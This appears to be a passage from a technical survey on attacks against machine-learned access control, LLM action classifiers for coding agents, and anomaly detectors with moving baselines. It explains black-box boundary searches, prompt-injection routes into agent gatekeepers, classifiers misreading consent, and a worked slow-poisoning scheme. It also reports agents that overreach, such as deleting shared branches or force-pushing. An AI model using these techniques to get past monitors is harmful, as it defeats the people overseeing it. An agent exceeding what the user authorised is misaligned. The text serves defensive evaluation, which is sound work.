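The model refuses a daytime request from the branch, with a score of −0.5. Changing only the time to evening, or only the place to head office, raises the score to +0.5, and the model grants access. An assessor who concludes that these are the most favourable values and sets both gets −0.5 again, and wrongly reports that the model is safe, even though an attacker can gain access by changing just one of them.

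Neural networks and large collections of decision trees can contain many such combinations. When there are few writable signals, the assessor can try every combination of their values. Five signals with ten possible values each need 100,000 runs for each starting request, which is practical for most models. Fifteen such signals would need 10^15 runs, so the assessor has to search a subset. Finding one altered request that gets through proves that the model is unsafe, but finding none doesn't prove that it is safe, because the assessor may have missed such a request.

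Gradient searches are especially unreliable on decision trees. A tree's score stays flat until an input crosses a threshold and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search. The attack fails, so the model looks stronger than it is. Developers can avoid part of this difficulty by building models that resist altered attributes, for instance by allowing each signal to move the score in only one direction.

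The check can also be too severe, because it may combine values that no real account could have, such as years of steady logins on an account created yesterday. When a request gets through, the assessor should confirm that somebody could produce it before treating it as a hole. An incomplete inventory causes the more dangerous mistake of missing a real hole, because the check doesn't alter signals wrongly listed as protected.

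### Attacks that see only the answer

A black-box attack doesn't require a copy of the model, which few attackers have, and relies only on the model's answers to requests. In *Toward secure and practical machine learning-based access control*, Balogun, GhasemiGol and colleagues (2026) applied such attacks to five types of deep-learning access control model, using synthetic and real-world data. They tested an RNN and an LSTM, which are designed for sequences, TabTransformer and DeepFM, which are designed for tabular data, and a deep belief network. The researchers had also changed the training to account for the constraints and dependencies between attributes that ordinary attribute-based systems have.

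The deep belief network consistently made the best access decisions, but the attacks exposed weaknesses across the systems. The problem therefore isn't limited to ResNets or to attackers who can see inside the model. Like the earlier experiment, this one tested models in a laboratory, so it doesn't show how often an attacker would get past a working system that also limits and records attempts.

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the model's decisions. The attack changes an input by increasing amounts until the decision flips. It then runs a binary search between the last failure and the first success to locate the decision boundary quickly. Finally, it moves individual values back towards the originals for as long as the new decision holds, to keep the overall change small.

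Suppose a colleague without the role, whose login frequency is 0.8, sends requests to gatekeeper B. It refuses those that claim an expertise of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and grants the one that claims 0.9375. These four requests are enough to place the boundary, which is at 0.9, between 0.875 and 0.9375, and the colleague never sees a score or a gradient.

Kazoom and colleagues tested eight models on five public datasets and steered between 95% and 100% of inputs to the answer they wanted. These results are only loosely relevant to access control. The datasets cover credit card approval, forest types, passengers on the *Titanic*, a balance scale and tic-tac-toe. The attack had to keep values valid but could change any attribute, whereas a role assigned by an administrator would be off limits. The reported average of three to ten iterations per attack also does not count every request to the model.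 One iteration can involve several requests, and the attack first ranks the inputs by their influence, which normally takes many more runs of the model.

Success rates also vary greatly with the method of attack, so a low rate may only mean that the tester used a weak attack. Kazoom and colleagues list results from an earlier black-box study of credit card decisions, in which success ranged from 32% against a decision tree to 86% against one simple linear model. Their own attack succeeded on about 96% of inputs to a decision tree for credit card approvals.

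### Whether attackers need gradients

Many security practitioners doubt that this research describes what criminals do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers defeat machine-learned systems with simple tactics. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or carefully optimised inputs. They also obtained from a security company about 9,000 web pages that its phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. The great majority looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades and still worked.

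A 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector had a similar result. The organisers ranked teams by how few requests they sent to the detector. The winners needed 320 and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that time matters more to attackers than the number of requests, so an attack that is efficient by the usual academic measure may take too long to be worthwhile for a criminal.

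They also stress that the model is only one part of the system an attacker faces. Facebook's spam detection had four layers. The first layers were meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that send many requests to learn from the answers. The system also delayed its responses, so a spammer could not easily tell which action had given them away.

Attackers face even tighter limits in network intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders normally cannot query these detectors or see their gradients, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another. It describes changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks.

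An access model is more exposed than a spam filter or an intrusion detector in one respect, because the person asking for a file usually finds out immediately whether they got it. But an organisation can record every refusal and limit how often an account may try.

The lack of recorded gradient attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an organisation that discovers a break-in can rarely tell how the attacker chose the inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the claim in their title, that real attackers don't compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes, keeps whichever works best and repeats. This search can replace the gradient in an otherwise similar attack, but the attacker needs more than a yes or no from the model to tell which failed attempt came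 closest.

For a model like gatekeeper B, even that is unnecessary. A colleague who wants the file and doesn't mind an implausible profile can enter the highest expertise rating and log in every day. The check with the most favourable values tests for this kind of attacker, so the dispute over gradients has little bearing on whether to run it. The dispute matters more for complicated models, which may wrongly grant access only for an odd combination of values that a person is unlikely to guess.

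## Letting a language model approve or block actions

The access models in the previous section take a fixed list of values, so an assessor can often try every value that an attacker could supply. This isn't possible when the gatekeeper reads text, because an attacker could write too many different things. Companies now use language models as gatekeepers for AI agents, programs in which another language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files and contacting other services. Before the agent acts, the gatekeeper reads the user's request and the agent's proposed action, then judges whether the user authorised the action.

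Agents read web pages, emails and files written by strangers, and an attacker can plant text in them that changes what the agent does. This attack is called *prompt injection*. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) treats it as an attack on the gatekeeper's inputs. If a document contains the words "also copy Bob", those words are only data, but a system that mixes data with instructions may follow them. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, models agreed with the majority of phone users on up to 86% of permission requests, but the researchers assumed that no app would plant text to trick the model.

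### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a language model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Auto mode became the default for most subscribers in August, after an experiment in which it caught more dangerous commands than 1,053 human testers did.

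Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: an attacker may have hijacked it, it may have a goal of its own, it may misjudge what an action will affect, or it may be "overeager" and go further than the user wanted to finish the task. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

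Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code sorts them in this order:

1. A fixed allowlist permits tools that cannot change anything, such as reading files and searching text. Users can add their own rules for particular commands, but auto mode suspends any rule it recognises as broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without a check, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
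3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, answers with a single token, the small unit of text that a language model produces. If the filter allows the action, it runs. Otherwise, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before making the final decision. This limits the compute used for reasoning to the few actions that the filter flags.

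Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Exfiltration attempts missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can't reduce the misses, because it can only release actions that the filter stopped. It released (8.5 − 0.4) / 8.5, or about 95%, of the false alarms, which prevents 810 wrongful blocks per 10,000 harmless actions. It also released (17 − 6.6) / (100 − 6.6), or about 11%, of the overeager actions that the filter had caught, and about 4% of the exfiltration attempts. Whether the reduction in false alarms justifies the extra misses depends on what the agent can reach. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

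With a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 200 harmless actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block, if errors are independent. Auto mode therefore lets the session continue after a block, and returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, it stops the agent and prompts the user.

### How little 52 cases can show

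A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The interval for the 1,000 exfiltration attempts is much narrower, at 4.4% to 7.3%, but it applies only to attempts like the ones Anthropic generated, which may not resemble those of a real thief.

Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or the action had raised a flag afterwards, so the set is missing dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the fast filter and to compare designs, and models usually do better on cases used for tuning than on new ones.

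*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently stress-tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed a far larger share of dangerous actions.

### Withholding text that could mislead the classifier

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or its tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations because an agent can produce persuasive excuses, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removed the tool results because they are the main route for prompt injection.

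Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address for "validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier is shown the agent's command but not the file. The command sends passwords to an address the user never mentioned, which is reason enough to block it.

This design removes two writable signals from the classifier's inputs, but others remain. A hijacked agent still writes the commands, although they have to do what the attacker wants, which limits how innocent they can look. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, which holds a project's standing instructions. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, auto mode ignores classifier rules in a project's settings files because whoever supplied the code could also have supplied the rules. CLAUDE.md can be part of the same project, so an assessor should list it as writable by anyone who can change the project's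 files.

When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's explanations and the tool results, it did worse on the overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent more room to present its actions favourably. A version that saw only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

The main drawback of withholding text is that the classifier can't tell where a piece of information came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. The configuration guide gives another example. The classifier normally assumes that a code repository is private. If the agent runs a command that shows the repository is public, the classifier receives the command but not its output. The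 user can fix this by stating in a message that the repository is public.

Provenance can also be lost when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its instructions as a user message, so a task that the first agent invented would look as if a person had authorised it. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions when the first agent sends them. It also reviews everything the second agent did before passing on the results, in case an injection hijacked that agent.

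Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing facts by other means. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier now receives the current state of the repository before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work. Anthropic made this change after a pilot in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks.

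*Auto-review* describes a different design for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which the reviewer sees the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts without changing anything. It can therefore find out more easily where a job number came from, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written.

Codex's reviewer judges only actions that would leave the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections aimed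 at running outside code or stealing data. Anthropic's auto mode caught 83% of overeager actions (a 17% miss rate), but the two rates for overeager actions aren't directly comparable because Anthropic's cases came from real sessions.

### Mistaking a general request for consent

Anthropic found that in most of auto mode's misses, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to shared code), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

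Judging whether a user has authorized an action is difficult because people rarely spell out every step they expect. Some users who ask for a tidy pull request want a force-push. A classifier that requires exact wording will interrupt those users, while one that infers permission will sometimes allow actions the user didn't want.

Anthropic's configuration guide now separates two kinds of rule. Soft rules cover destructive actions such as force-pushes, and the user can override them by naming the exact action, as in "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo". Hard rules apply whatever the user says, and by default they cover data exfiltration. Apparent consent is therefore no longer grounds for allowing an action that the classifier recognises as exfiltration, though the classifier may still fail to recognise it. For actions that must never happen, the guide recommends a separate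 deny rule, which Claude Code applies before the classifier runs.

The classifier relies on the user's messages for evidence of consent, so those messages need protection. *Ajar* (2026) tested which actions agent defences still permit, and auto mode allowed every action that the researchers requested in a user message. Auto mode's designers mostly intended this, since users should be able to authorise actions. But a company that feeds customers' emails to an agent as user messages gives strangers the same authority.

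A user can also approve a command without knowing everything it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that users had explicitly requested and auto mode allowed. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file. The other updated a database and also deleted three of its tables.

The paper proposes running each command in a sandbox first and giving the approver a short report of what changed. In the database example, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify blocking the command. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full record. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. The report gives the approver evidence of a command's effects that doesn't depend on the agent's explanation, but it covers only what happened in the trial run.

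### Letting a written policy make the decision

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) limits the language model to answering five fixed questions about each proposed action. A written policy then uses the answers to allow or deny the action. This is attribute-based access control in which a model fills in the attributes.

In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob an overpayment of $1,500. While checking her transactions, the agent finds a note in which an attacker, Eve, impersonates Alice and tells the agent to send Eve $1,500. If the agent proposes that transfer, the model should give the answers in the first column below. The second column shows the answers for the refund that Alice wanted.

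| Question | Transfer to Eve | Transfer to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action, or only a conversation? | Action | Action |
| How clear is the request? | Clear | Clear |
| Could the action cause irreversible harm or reveal private data? | High risk | High risk |
| Does the tool serve the user's goal? | Directly | Directly |
| Do the details of the action fit the request? | No | Yes |

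The policy then applies the first of these rules that matches:

1. Deny if the user wants only a conversation.
2. Deny if the request is incomprehensible.
3. Deny if the tool doesn't serve the user's goal.
4. Deny if the details don't fit the request.
5. Deny if the request is ambiguous and the risk is high.
6. Deny if the risk is high and the tool is merely helpful.
7. Allow if the risk is low.
8. Allow if the request is clear and the tool either serves it directly or is a necessary step.
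9. Deny anything else.

Rule 4 stops the transfer to Eve, and the system tells the agent why. The agent then proposes the transfer to Bob, which rule 8 allows. A rule about the tool alone could not have blocked the first transfer and allowed the second, because both use the same money-transfer tool.

The five questions have 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 possible combinations of answers, and the policy allows only eight of them. An assessor can check all 96, but cannot check every text that the model might read before answering. If the model wrongly judges that Eve's account fits Alice's request, the policy will allow the transfer.

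Unlike auto mode's classifier, MetaPermit's model reads tool results, including Eve's note. Ma and colleagues argue that retrieved text can't influence the first two answers because they depend only on the user's request, but in the version they tested, one model produced all five answers together from a prompt that included the tool results. When they added hostile text, the answer about whether the user wanted an action changed in the attacker's favour in 2.1% of cases, and the answer about clarity in 1.1%. Some of these changes may have been random, since the model's answers often vary between identical runs. A designer could prevent retrieved text from influencing these two answers by generating them in a separate model call whose prompt contains only the user's request.

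### MetaPermit's results

Ma and colleagues tested each of three models on 7,545 attack cases, using the same model as both the agent and the source of the five answers:

| Model | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, MetaPermit | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, MetaPermit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-235B | 26.49% | 0.00% | 62.37% | 50.13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.85% | 0.08% | 62.77% | 53.92% |
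| Qwen3-8B | 9.01% | 1.50% | 45.63% | 31.94% |

The 0.08% for MiniMax represents six cases. The researchers examined them and found that the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning and that no malicious action had run.

Most of the lost work came from three sets of open-ended tasks. With Qwen3-235B, the share of tasks completed fell from 45% to 9% for shopping, from 61% to 15% for daily life and from 69% to 19% for GitHub. These sets include third-party instructions that may be useful, so the agent sometimes needs to act on text the user didn't write. The refund is an easier case because Alice named the recipient. If she had asked the agent to pay a bill in her inbox, the correct account number would also have come from retrieved text, and the model would have had to judge whether to trust it.

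The researchers also compared MetaPermit with a guard in which the same model directly output "permit" or "deny". When they ran 50 queries 20 times each with MiniMax, MetaPermit gave the same decision every time for 42% of the queries, compared with 32% for the direct guard, so even MetaPermit was inconsistent on most queries. In a separate comparison on samples of the attack cases, agents completed more tasks with MetaPermit than with the direct guard (46% against 42% with MiniMax, and 29% against 13% with Qwen3-235B).

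The five questions may not explain the whole difference. MetaPermit's prompt also included a warning that tool results were untrusted and might contain injections, which the direct guard's prompt lacked. A fairer comparison would include the same warning in both prompts.

All 7,545 cases used one of five standard attack templates from AgentDojo, a public set of tests for agents. Nobody wrote these templates to defeat MetaPermit, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against an adaptive attacker. With MiniMax, more than 97% of the attacks failed even without a defence, so MetaPermit had little to prevent. *Ajar* also points out that the success rate records only whether the attacker's own action went through, not what else the defence would have permitted.

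Ma and colleagues ran one harder test, in which they gave MiniMax 95 malicious actions along with text that revealed the questions and the rule for allowing an action, and told the model how to answer. The model's answer about risk often changed, either because of the text or by chance, but the policy allowed none of the actions. This is better evidence than the templates provide. But zero successes in 95 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and an adaptive attacker would rewrite the text after each failure.

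### Comparing Claude Code with Codex

In July 2026, a company called Trajectory Labs compared how well Claude Code and Codex resisted prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results, but did not see the 72 attack scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per model:

| Agent and model | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewer |
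|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% for each model |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack on their own, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Codex's Auto-review had far more to stop, and it cut successful attacks by about 69%. These results therefore don't show that auto mode is the better gatekeeper. To compare them, a tester would have to give both the same proposed actions.

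Repeating each scenario also makes the sample look larger than it is, because ten runs of one attack are much less varied than ten different attacks. Even with zero successes in 72 scenarios, attacks could still work in up to about 4% of similar ones. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to any of the models in the table. It also used its own browser connection for both agents, so the tests left out the protections in each company's browser extension.

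OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test and about a week before Anthropic published the results. Anthropic acknowledges that the update could change Codex's figures.

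## Stopping attackers from shifting the baseline of normal behaviour

The gatekeepers in the last two sections keep the same model until somebody retrains or replaces it. Many anomaly detectors instead update their baseline continually, because people change jobs and projects. An attacker who controls an account therefore supplies some of the training data.

An attacker can get past such a detector in two ways. In *mimicry*, the attacker stays within what the detector already accepts as normal. In *slow poisoning*, the attacker goes slightly beyond the usual level every day, so the detector gradually accepts more. The two attacks need different defences. For example, freezing the baseline stops slow poisoning but not mimicry.

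### Mimicry

The standard account of mimicry comes from Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, who developed an idea from an earlier paper by Wagner and Dean. They define two sets. A contains every sequence of actions that the detector accepts, and M contains every sequence that achieves the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack exists exactly when the sets overlap:

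A ∩ M ≠ ∅

M is usually larger than it looks, because an attacker can reorder steps, replace one step with an equivalent one, or add steps that have no effect.

Wagner and Soto tested whether an attack could evade pH, a research detector that recorded the requests a program made to the operating system. During training, pH stored every run of six consecutive requests, and it later treated any run it had not stored as a mismatch. They trained it on two days of file downloads and confirmed that it detected a published attack on the file server. They then ran an automated search for a version of the attack that would produce no mismatches. The first search failed because three of the attack's steps never occurred in normal use. After they replaced those steps with others that did similar harm, the search found a sequence with no mismatches. They checked this sequence against the stored runs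 but did not build a working attack from it.

The experiment is over twenty years old and provides little evidence of how often attackers get past current products. The definition still applies, and two defences follow from it. A stricter threshold makes A smaller but causes more false alarms. Measuring another feature of behaviour can also help if the attacker's goal requires an unusual value of it. For instance, a thief can take a normal number of files but may have to send them to an unfamiliar destination.

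An attacker can also use other people's data to learn what normal behaviour looks like. *Context-Awareness for Adversarial and Defensive Machine Learning Methods in Cybersecurity* (Quintal, 2020) simulated an attack on a project that collects sensor readings from volunteers' phones. The attack altered a victim's readings using data from participants in similar circumstances, and 99% of the alterations went undetected.

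### An insider played by a language model

*HBEE* (Ferrel, 2026) simulated an insider who tries to look ordinary. The same small language model played all 100 employees, who posted messages in five chat channels over 100 turns. In most runs, one employee was a mole told to steal data secretly. Some moles were also told to be cautious and unremarkable. In each turn, employees could name a colleague they suspected. In some runs they judged independently, and in others they could see one another's suspicions. Ferrel fixed the hypotheses in advance and ran each of five conditions 20 times.

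Ferrel expected colleagues to suspect a cautious mole more than a random innocent employee, but found the opposite. By turn 60, the median mole had no accusers and the median innocent employee had two. Ferrel concludes that pooling colleagues' suspicions can backfire when the insider is careful.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion because it can't show what caution or shared suspicion contributed. Only half of its 40 moles were told to be cautious, and all 40 came from runs in which colleagues did not share suspicions. The innocent employees came from separate runs without a mole.

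Ferrel also ranked all 100 employees by how suspicious they looked. The moles without instructions to be cautious had a median rank of 51, about what chance would produce. Since the detector could not find even these moles, it was a poor test of whether caution helps a mole escape. Ferrel decided beforehand to treat an average change of up to five places as no difference, and reports that caution made no detectable difference to the rank. But the 95% confidence interval for each of the four estimates extended more than 15 places in at least one direction, so a substantial effect remains possible.

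The simulation is also far from a real office. In each turn, an employee produced only a message, a stress level, an activity label and sometimes the name of a suspect, so there were no file transfers for a detector to measure. Contact between employees was much more even than in emails from Enron, the American energy company. On a scale where 0 means perfectly even, the simulation scored 0.213 and the Enron network 0.730, although the two figures measure slightly different things. Ferrel had committed in advance to making no claims about real organisations if this check failed, and made none. Of the 40 runs with cautious moles, 23 also failed Ferrel's check that the mole was behaving cautiously. Ferrel attributes this to a scripted crisis at turn 50, after which every employee had to write in a fixed format.

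HBEE is therefore a reason to test reports from colleagues before relying on them, but it doesn't show that they fail. Ferrel also describes Chimera, which also used language models to simulate company staff and produced a dataset of 25 billion events. Existing detectors did substantially worse on this dataset than on the older standard one. Neither project tested slow poisoning.

### How an attacker raises a moving baseline

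Suppose a detector tracks how much data an account sends out each day. After each day, it moves the baseline by a tenth of the gap between that day's amount and the current baseline:

new baseline = old baseline + 0.1 × (today's amount − old baseline)

It raises an alert when a day's amount exceeds 1.5 times the baseline. The account normally sends 1 GB a day.

An attacker who takes over the account sends 1.49 times the baseline every day, just below the limit. The gap is always 0.49 times the baseline, so the baseline rises by 4.9% a day. The increase compounds:

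| Days of poisoning | Baseline | Amount that triggers an alert |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0 GB | 1.5 GB |
| 10 | 1.6 GB | 2.4 GB |
| 30 | 4.2 GB | 6.3 GB |
| 48 | 9.9 GB | 14.9 GB |

After 48 days, the account can send nearly ten times as much per day as it could at the start, and the detector has never raised an alert. In Wagner and Soto's terms, the attacker has enlarged A until it includes a theft it used to exclude. A thief can also stay below the original limit and take longer, but that is a separate problem because it doesn't require shifting the baseline.

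Many detectors leave flagged days out of their training data. This doesn't prevent the attack, because none of the attacker's days is flagged, and it causes false alarms for honest staff. If someone's new job doubles their traffic, the detector never learns the new level and raises an alert every day until a person resets the baseline.

### Early measurements of slow poisoning

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) measured the effect of poisoning on a detector for internet backbone traffic. The detector used principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data, and flagged traffic that departed from them. It retrained each week on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it had flagged.

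The simulated attacker wanted to send a flood of traffic along one route undetected. Before the flood, the attacker added junk traffic to that route, mostly when it was already busy. This made the route's traffic more variable, so the detector came to treat large swings there as normal.

The detector missed 3.67% of floods before the poisoning and 28% after one week of junk that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%. A slower attack, called "Boiling Frog", started with little junk and added more each week. When traffic on the route grew by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. To make the detector miss 50% of floods after a single week, the attacker had to raise traffic by about 18%, which is more conspicuous. In the slower versions of the attack, the detector rejected only about 5% of the junk each week.

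The one-week tests used real traffic from an American research network in 2004. The tests over several weeks used synthetic traffic, because the network's real traffic changed too much from week to week for the detector to work consistently even without an attack. The synthetic traffic was stable, which should have made the detector's task easier. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that a detector has trouble telling ordinary drift from poisoning in real traffic.

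### How far an attacker can push the centre

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out limits on this kind of attack for a simple detector. The detector represents each event as a point and flags any new event more than a distance r from the centre of the last n events. The attacker's best strategy is to place each event at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack they want the detector to eventually accept.

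Each such event moves the centre by r/n, so i events move it by i/n radii. If the detector instead keeps every event it has ever seen, each new one counts for less, and the movement is at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. With 1,000 events at the start, the attacker needs:

| Distance to move the centre | Detector keeps the last 1,000 events | Detector keeps every event |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 radius | 1,000 events | at least 1,718 |
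| 2 radii | 2,000 events | at least 6,389 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 events | at least 19,086 |

Keeping all past data makes poisoning very difficult, as Nelson and Joseph showed in 2006. But it also prevents the detector from adapting to changes in honest behaviour, which is the reason for updating it.

The result is quite different if honest events keep arriving among the attacker's. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the events, and the centre has already moved by D radii. The attacker's events push it outwards with strength ν, while the honest events pull it back with average strength (1 − ν)D. The two balance when

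D = ν / (1 − ν)

On average, the attacker can't move the centre further than this, however long the attack lasts. If the attacker supplies 10% of the events, the limit is 0.11 radii, and if they supply half, it is one radius. The formula assumes that the detector continues to accept all honest events. If it wrongly rejects a few, the limit rises slightly.

Kloft and Laskov checked the formula with real web requests and 20 types of attack on web servers. According to the formula, an attacker needed to control 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the type of attack. For one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, the simulated attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. These shares are small partly because the attacks resembled ordinary requests and started only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region.

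The formula suggests that the baseline for a single account is the easiest to poison. In the organisation of 2,000 people, one account produces about 500 of the million daily events. With a single baseline for the whole company, ν would be 0.0005 and the attacker could hardly move it. If the account has its own baseline, and a thief produces as many events as its owner, ν is one half. For an automated account that only the attacker uses, ν is 1 and there is no limit on how far the attacker can move the baseline. However, a company-wide baseline applies the same standard to everyone, even though 6 GB a day is normal for a video editor and strange for an accountant.

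### What each protection costs

The table compares several protections for the account that normally sends 1 GB a day. The second column shows how much an attacker can send in one day without an alert after 30 days of poisoning. The other two columns show how many alerts an honest employee causes when a new project permanently raises their traffic to 2 GB or 6 GB a day. Here the detector does learn from flagged days, so alerts about honest changes eventually stop unless a fixed limit applies.

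| Protection | Largest quiet day for the attacker | Alerts when honest traffic doubles | Alerts when it rises sixfold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6.3 GB | 4 | 9 |
| Update by a twentieth of the gap instead of a tenth | 3.1 GB | 8 | 18 |
| Alert at 0.5 GB above the baseline instead of 1.5 times | 3.0 GB | 7 | 22 |
| Let the baseline rise by at most 1% a day | 2.0 GB | 29 | 140 |
| Use the median of the last 31 days | 2.2 GB | 16 | 16 |
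| Wait 14 days before learning from a day | 2.1 GB | 18 | 23 |
| Add an absolute ceiling of 5 GB | 5.0 GB | 4 | Every day |
| Add a limit of three times the colleagues' median (1 GB) | 3.0 GB | 4 | Every day |
| Add a limit of three times a frozen copy of the baseline | 3.0 GB | 4 | Every day, until someone renews the copy |

Capping how far the baseline can move each day greatly slows the attacker but causes many more false alarms about honest staff. If 20 of the 2,000 employees double their traffic in a month, the unprotected detector raises 80 false alarms about them and the capped one raises 580. A team that can read 50 alerts a day would use more than a third of its monthly capacity on those 20 people. A patient attacker can still raise the capped baseline tenfold in 232 days.

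Delayed learning has a similar drawback, but it gives the security team time to discover a theft and discard the affected days before the detector learns from them. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data for about 24 hours. During that time, the system can check whether false alarms are rising and, if they are, stop learning and return to an earlier safe version. This check works for their detector because moving the centre towards an attack leaves some honest events outside the accepted region on the other side. It wouldn't work for the detector in the table, which only flags high values, because poisoning raises its limit and honest staff then cause fewer false alarms.

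A median protects mainly against a few extreme days. If an attacker sends 31 GB in one day and the reviewer dismisses the alert, the ordinary baseline jumps from 1 GB to 4 GB, while the median doesn't move. But an attacker who controls the account every day supplies most of the last 31 values after 16 days, and the median then rises to 1.49 GB. Repeating this raises the median tenfold in 96 days. A simple average over the same 31-day window would take about 90 days to rise as much, so most of the improvement in the table comes from using a longer history rather than the median.

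Medians are more useful when many people contribute to the data. Rubinstein and colleagues switched their backbone detector from the standard measure of variation to one based on medians, and changed how it set its threshold. They report that the new version performed about as well as the old one on clean data and far better on poisoned data.

The last three protections in the table are limits that the attacker can't raise by changing the account's own behaviour, so waiting longer doesn't help. They work less well for people with unusual jobs. An absolute ceiling of 5 GB flags the video editor every day, unless editors have a higher ceiling. Comparison with colleagues works better when a whole team starts a large project, because the team's median rises too. An attacker would need to control about half of the team's accounts to raise that median without the team's help. But the comparison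 helps little with somebody whose job nobody else does.

A frozen copy remains useful for such people if the security team made it before the attack began. The team can also set an alert for when the live baseline first reaches 1.5 times the frozen one. The attacker in the example triggers this alert after nine days. An employee whose traffic doubles triggers it after seven, so each honest change adds one extra alert rather than weeks of them. The reviewer must then find out why the traffic grew before renewing the copy, because approving the new level without checking would give the attacker a higher starting point.

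## Working out how many false alarms a detector will raise

Most protections against slow poisoning add false alarms, and a team can read only a limited number of alerts. Harmless events vastly outnumber hostile ones, so whether a detector stays within that limit depends mainly on how often it flags harmless events. A team can estimate the number of false alarms before it buys or builds a detector.

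### The base-rate calculation

Axelsson introduces the problem with a medical test. The test is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. In a population of a million, 100 people are sick and 99 of them test positive. But 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999, also test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill. People usually guess much higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

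The same reasoning applies to alerts. If p is the share of events that are hostile (the base rate), Bayes' rule gives

precision = (p × recall) / [p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate]

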